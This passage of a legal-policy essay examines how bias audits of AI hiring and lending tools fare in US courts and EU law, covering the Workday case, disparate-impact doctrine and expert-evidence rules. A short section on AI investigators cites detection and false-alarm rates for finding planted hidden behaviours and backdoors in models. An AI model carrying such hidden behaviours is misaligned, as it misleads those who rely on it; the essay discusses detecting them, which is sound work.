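If the plaintiffs had the applications and the tools' scores, their expert could measure disparities without Workday's tests. They asked the court to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but Beeler refused this too. A party to a lawsuit must produce only what it possesses or controls, and control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's contract, the customer owns its data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Another clause allows Workday to release data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday control.

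The plaintiffs therefore have to ask employers one at a time. Some employers told them to get the data from Workday, Maatman and colleagues report. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution but did not impose one.

Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the EEOC and the office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses its own AI tools to hire, so the reports are relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. But they are a poor substitute for applicant data, because the standard EEOC form only counts a company's employees by race, sex and type of job. It doesn't record their ages or include the people the company rejected.

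### What the ruling encourages companies to do

Under the ruling, a company can advertise that it tests its software for bias and still withhold evidence of a serious fault from the people the fault has harmed, provided that its lawyers designed the tests in order to give legal advice. Houston Harbaugh calls the ruling a "roadmap" and advises companies to involve lawyers from the start, to keep these tests separate from any that a regulator requires, and to cite good results in court only if they are willing to hand over the data.

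One argument for the privilege is that companies might stop looking for problems if they had to give every bad result to their opponents, whereas a company that tests in private can at least fix what it finds. Earnest, the student lender, allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. But the privilege applies whether or not the company fixes anything. It also undermines Kleinberg and colleagues' hope that algorithms would make discrimination easier to prove. The plaintiffs can't see Workday's measurements of bias, which are a kind of evidence no human manager could supply.

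Together, the ruling and New York's law give employers a reason to keep their test results secret. An employer that obeys Local Law 144 and posts a bad ratio gives potential claimants evidence, and *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered such employers protection from lawsuits. If lawyers commission the same analysis for legal advice, the employer can keep it private. Legislators could reduce this incentive by making companies submit test results to a regulator, since Beeler relied partly on Workday not having done so. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company that tests routinely for business reasons would have a weaker claim to privilege.

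### The dispute over a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, with proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the group of older applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings, which contain the company's arguments rather than findings by the court.

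Workday says that it only supplies software and didn't make any of the hiring decisions in dispute. It says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It also says that two different companies built the three tools using different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. Workday adds that, for the great majority of the 15,000 older applicants, there is no evidence that any of the tools scored or ranked them.

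Workday's most damaging argument, if correct, is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs would then lack expert evidence on two of the three things they must prove for the age claim, partly because of their lawyers' delays and partly because of the rule that kept them from getting the customers' data. An expert might be able to fill the gap by estimating ages from graduation dates, if the applications include them. In an earlier age case against Google, the court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates as a proxy for age, though only to decide whom to notify.

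Workday also cites the plaintiffs' written statements, in which they reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the tools and nearly 500 that had not. Workday takes this as a sign that its AI made no difference. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers keep rejecting them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the tools were badly biased.

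A sound comparison would use all the applicants at each employer. Suppose employers without the tools interview 12% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, while employers with the tools interview 12% and 7%.

| | Younger applicants interviewed | Older applicants interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 12% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Tools on | 12% | 7% | 0.58 |

The lower ratio would suggest that the tools are the cause, although employers that switch them on may differ in other ways. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched the tools on would address much of that problem. Either test could support or undermine the age claim without anyone examining how the software works. But both need applicants' ages and results from employers, and Workday says the plaintiffs don't have the ages.

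Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the age group, each of those applicants would have to sue alone, and few could afford a statistical study on this scale.

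## What courts require of audit evidence

An audit won't help a claimant in court if it doesn't bear on anything the claimant has to prove, or if the judge finds its method too unreliable to admit. Workday says its opponents' expert never analysed age. If that is true, the expert's report would do little for the older applicants, however reliable its method.

In the United States, discrimination law determines what a claimant must prove, and the Federal Rules of Evidence determine which expert findings federal judges will admit. Both were in dispute in 2026. The Justice Department told the EEOC that the agency's main guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional, and the committee that drafts evidence rules put off a rule about AI.

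### What a claimant has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on job discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements shut out more Black applicants than White ones and had no significant connection with doing the job well. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

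The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts job performance. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

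Suppose a screening model passes 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. The claimant's expert shows that the model produced this gap, not the recruiters who read the applications afterwards. The employer shows that applicants with higher scores did better in the job. The expert then retrains the model without postcodes and finds that the new version predicts performance equally well and raises the ratio to 0.85. If the employer insists on keeping the old model, it loses. If it had failed to link scores to performance, it would have lost before the claimant needed the second model.

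Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice when a claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This exception suits a neural network, whose weights all work together, and a claimant could raise it if a defendant demands to know which input or weight is the "particular practice" that caused the gap. The exception is harder to apply to a hiring process that combines a model, a phone interview and a written test, because the employer's records may let an expert measure each stage.

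Business necessity is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment. The claimant can also win compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII does not allow for disparate impact.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, challenged this framework in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June. The EEOC's chair had asked for the office's view. The office concluded that the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. In its view, they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, which pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

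Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost such a claim. The office argues that the threat of liability pushed the city into discriminating.

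The office reads the disparate-impact provisions as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly, and does not ask anyone to ignore them. A gap between groups would make an employer liable only if the circumstances strongly suggested that the employer had discriminated on purpose. The office would change all three steps to apply this reading.

| Issue | Existing framework | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
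|---|---|---|
| Cause | Claimant shows that a particular practice caused the gap | The same, with a stricter demand for facts from the start of the lawsuit |
| Business reason | Employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful |
| Alternative | Claimant needs one only if the employer has justified the practice | Claimant always needs one, and it must be equally effective |

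According to the Justice Department, employers' use of aptitude tests, SAT scores or criminal record checks is not unlawful merely because results differ between groups. An employer could similarly argue that a language model that ranks résumés is at least "helpful" because it saves recruiters time and reads applicants' qualifications. On this reading, the employer might never need evidence that the highest-ranked applicants make better workers.

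The 1978 guidelines call for such evidence in the form of a validation study. The office objects that employers must document 34 "essential" items to show that scores correlate with performance, and that typical employers can't understand the requirements. That is a fair complaint about paperwork, but general language models aren't trained to predict job performance, so without some kind of validation the employer doesn't know whether the model's rankings predict it. Burrows thinks civil rights law should judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

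Other statutes govern lending, but if a court had applied the requirement of an equally effective alternative there, it would probably have settled the dispute at Upstart in the company's favour. The monitor's Model 2 would have approved more Black applicants but reduced the expected profit of banks and investors by 3.6%. The office counts cost as part of effectiveness and would side with the company wherever either is "reasonably debatable", so a lender could reject almost any fairer model.

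Under the office's opinion, claimants could still offer statistical gaps between groups as evidence of intent, for example to show a "pattern or practice" of deliberate discrimination. The office also takes no position on age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute, so its opinion does not cover the age claim against Workday.

### Whom the opinion binds, and what its critics say

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note for employers, says the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) treats it as affecting all executive agencies that enforce the relevant statutes. According to both, the opinion does not change the law that courts apply.

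Rejected applicants can therefore still sue under Title VII, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). A state attorney general brought the case against Earnest, and the Workday plaintiffs are private individuals who have added claims under California law. The National Women's Law Center warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk.

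The EEOC's retreat still matters because the agency can investigate an employer and demand records before anyone sues, while private claimants must first get a lawsuit under way, often without knowing what software rejected them. Three weeks after the opinion, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). Its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360.

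On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because its 1964 text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the office relies heavily on a separate opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and offers no evidence that disparate-impact law makes employers decide by race. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal safeguards that lead employers to check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

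The critics describe current law more accurately. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the company. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Court did not rest its decision on them.

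It is harder to predict whether today's Supreme Court would follow *Griggs*. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited a comparable rule in voting law to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the office adopts that test. The former EEOC leaders respond that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts, and that this has little in common with hiring.

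### What "intent" can mean for a model

A network cannot be a defendant and has no motives for a court to examine, so a claimant has to prove the intent of the company that built or used it. People at the company could form that intent when they choose a target variable, pick one of several equally accurate models, or continue after seeing biased results.

Showing that a company knew about its model's discriminatory results may not be enough to prove discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about government hiring, the Supreme Court held that a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if it was chosen because of its effect on a group, not in spite of that effect. A company that learns its model passes over women, and keeps using it because it is cheap, will say that it acted in spite of the effect.

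Disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The prediction was accurate, but the Supreme Court held the practice unlawful because each woman would have paid less if she had been a man. That comparison is very close to a paired test. If an employer gives its model a column for sex and the model scores women lower because of it, the model's accuracy will not be a defence.

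A model that infers race from other information is harder to classify. Suppose a résumé screener isn't given applicants' race, but a paired test shows it favours White-sounding names, and the gap disappears when an auditor neutralises a direction for race in its activations. A claimant could argue this is disparate treatment because the applicant would have got an interview but for a signal of race. The claimant could also point out that the employer handed the decision to the software. An employer is generally responsible when a manager rejects someone because of race, even if company policy forbids it.

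The employer would answer that a network, unlike a prejudiced manager, has no motive, and that if nobody at the company knew or suspected that the model used race, nobody there acted because of it. Evidence from the activations can help answer the narrower factual question of whether the model was responding to race or to something else about the name, such as the social class it suggests, but it can't settle the employer's legal argument.

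The same evidence becomes much more useful once the employer has seen it. If an auditor reports in March that the screener depends on race and that a free edit removes the dependence, an employer still using the unedited model in December can't claim it didn't know. The Office of Legal Counsel's own reasoning helps the claimant, because the office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference of intent. The employer would probably reply that the edited model isn't equally effective. Karvonen and Marks did not test how well their edited models choose staff, so their results would not settle that dispute.

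Employers might also fear a lawsuit from the other side. The office holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who trains fifty models and picks the one with the best impact ratio comes close to that description. Neutralising a direction for race is easier to defend, because the purpose is to stop race from affecting decisions, whatever proportions result. *Ricci* also lets employers consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An employer is therefore safer auditing the model before screening anyone than throwing out results afterwards.

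### When a judge will hear an expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must show four things:

- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The party offering the evidence must show that it more likely than not meets each requirement. Rulemakers added this standard to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules.

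Courts judge whether a method is reliable using questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy every one, so a new technique can be admissible before it is widely accepted. Even if the method is reliable, the evidence must also be relevant to the dispute.

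#### Impact ratios

An impact ratio should easily meet courts' requirements for evidence. Anyone with the data can recalculate it, and standard statistical tests show how likely a gap that large would be by chance. Those calculations would remain valid even if the EEOC withdrew the four-fifths rule.

The data is easier to challenge. In at least one of New York's published audits, the "scores" were random numbers, which could hardly count as sufficient facts about a hiring tool. Upstart's monitor estimated race from surnames and addresses, so an expert using that method would have to determine how much errors in the estimates could change the ratio. A ratio for a whole hiring process doesn't show which stage caused the gap, which the claimant must also prove.

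#### Paired tests

An auditor can measure the false-alarm rate of a paired test directly, by running it on pairs of names that signal the same race. Any "racial" gap it reports between them is a false alarm. If 100 of these dummy tests produce none, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a method with a 3% rate would get through 100 tests without a false alarm only about one time in twenty:

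0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Researchers have used paired applications to study human employers for decades, which helps courts accept the method. The opposing party is more likely to attack how the expert applied it. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps between paired applicants when the prompt described a real employer, so a judge could reasonably exclude a test that used a different prompt or a later version of the model than the system in dispute.

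#### Feature attribution

SHAP, the most common method, has a large published literature and wide commercial use. A judge should still ask which uses experts accept it for, because two correct versions of the calculation can give opposite answers about whether an applicant's college contributed to a refusal. The method's error rate is meaningful only once the expert has said which question the calculation is meant to answer.

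An expert could improve the evidence by choosing a version of SHAP before seeing the results, then changing the inputs to check whether the model responds as SHAP implies. Researchers can also test SHAP on models they have built to ignore a particular input. Without such checks, each side could hire an expert whose preferred version supports its case.

#### Activation directions

Courts would ask harder questions about error in evidence from a network's activations. If an auditor reports that neutralising a direction for race changes the model's decisions, the other side can at least test that claim.

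The auditor can also calculate how easily an unrelated edit might have done as well. Suppose the auditor neutralises m other directions in the same way, and k of them shrink the gap at least as much as the race direction does. If the race direction were nothing special, the chance of its ranking so high would be

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the tested direction does better than all 100 others, p is 1/101, or about 1%. A low p is too easy to get when the other directions are chosen at random, since most of them probably affect nothing that matters. Directions for other facts about applicants, such as their hobbies or home town, would be a fairer comparison.

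That calculation covers one model. To know how often the method goes wrong, a court would want results from models known to use race and from models known not to. Researchers also disagree about what a successful edit proves. A judge could sensibly admit the model's decisions before and after the edit as an experiment, but not let the expert testify that the direction is the model's own concept of race.

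#### AI investigators

*AuditBench*'s best tool led to the planted behaviour in 58% of investigations, but the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. A civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. With both rates, a court could work out whether an accusation meets that standard:

likelihood ratio = detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

odds after the accusation = odds before × likelihood ratio

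If one model in twenty has a hidden fault, the odds that a given model is faulty are 1 to 19 before the audit. An accusation is then more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is above 19. Bulut's reviewer detected 85% of one kind of backdoor with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, a ratio of about 39. An investigator that detects 58% of faults would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less.

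An expert can avoid much of this problem by using the investigator only to find leads, then reproducing for the court any harmful conversations it turns up.

### When nobody calls an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the tool's output without an expert. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). In a bias case, a manager who knows nothing about AI might use an AI investigator to test the company's hiring tool, then read the court the investigator's finding that the tool is fair.

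Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702. The Advisory Committee published it for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it yet. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit, and that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department, which had voted against publishing the rule, thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence.

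The committee's revised draft covers only AI and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain "how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances. The word "how" could cause trouble with neural networks, because an expert may be able to show from thousands of trials that a system is reliable without being able to explain how it reaches its answers. Judges might exclude a well-tested tool if they read the rule strictly, or accept a plausible explanation of the network in place of test results if they read it loosely.

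Bellin proposes using the rule against hearsay, which generally bars second-hand statements. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026).

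Most outputs of a model tested for bias would probably fall outside such a rule. When an expert reports that a screener accepted one version of a résumé and rejected the other, the two answers are offered as facts about what the screener did, not as proof that it judged the applicant correctly. But a party who offers a model's statement that it is or isn't biased as true is treating the model as an expert on itself. Some models in *AuditBench* reported faults they didn't have when researchers steered them towards honesty, which is a good reason to demand outside proof of such statements.

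### Explanations and records in Europe

In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision without first suing for discrimination. The Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

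That kind of explanation resembles a paired test. A company can change the income entered for a customer, run the model again and report whether the customer would have got the contract, even if nobody understands the network's weights. But the customer learns only about their own case, so they still can't tell whether the model treats women or ethnic minorities worse.

Under the European ruling, a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Workday withheld its bias tests from its opponents on grounds of legal privilege, not trade secrecy, so the ruling would not necessarily have made it disclose them. Claimants in Europe also have an advantage in discrimination cases because, once they establish a presumption of discrimination, the company must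 disprove it, as Meta was required to do in the Netherlands.

The EU's AI Act would add to the records available. It classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must document how they work, examine the training data for bias and build in automatic logging. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for such systems. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs data on applicants' sex or ethnicity as well as the logs. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, but the Act makes a limited exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias.
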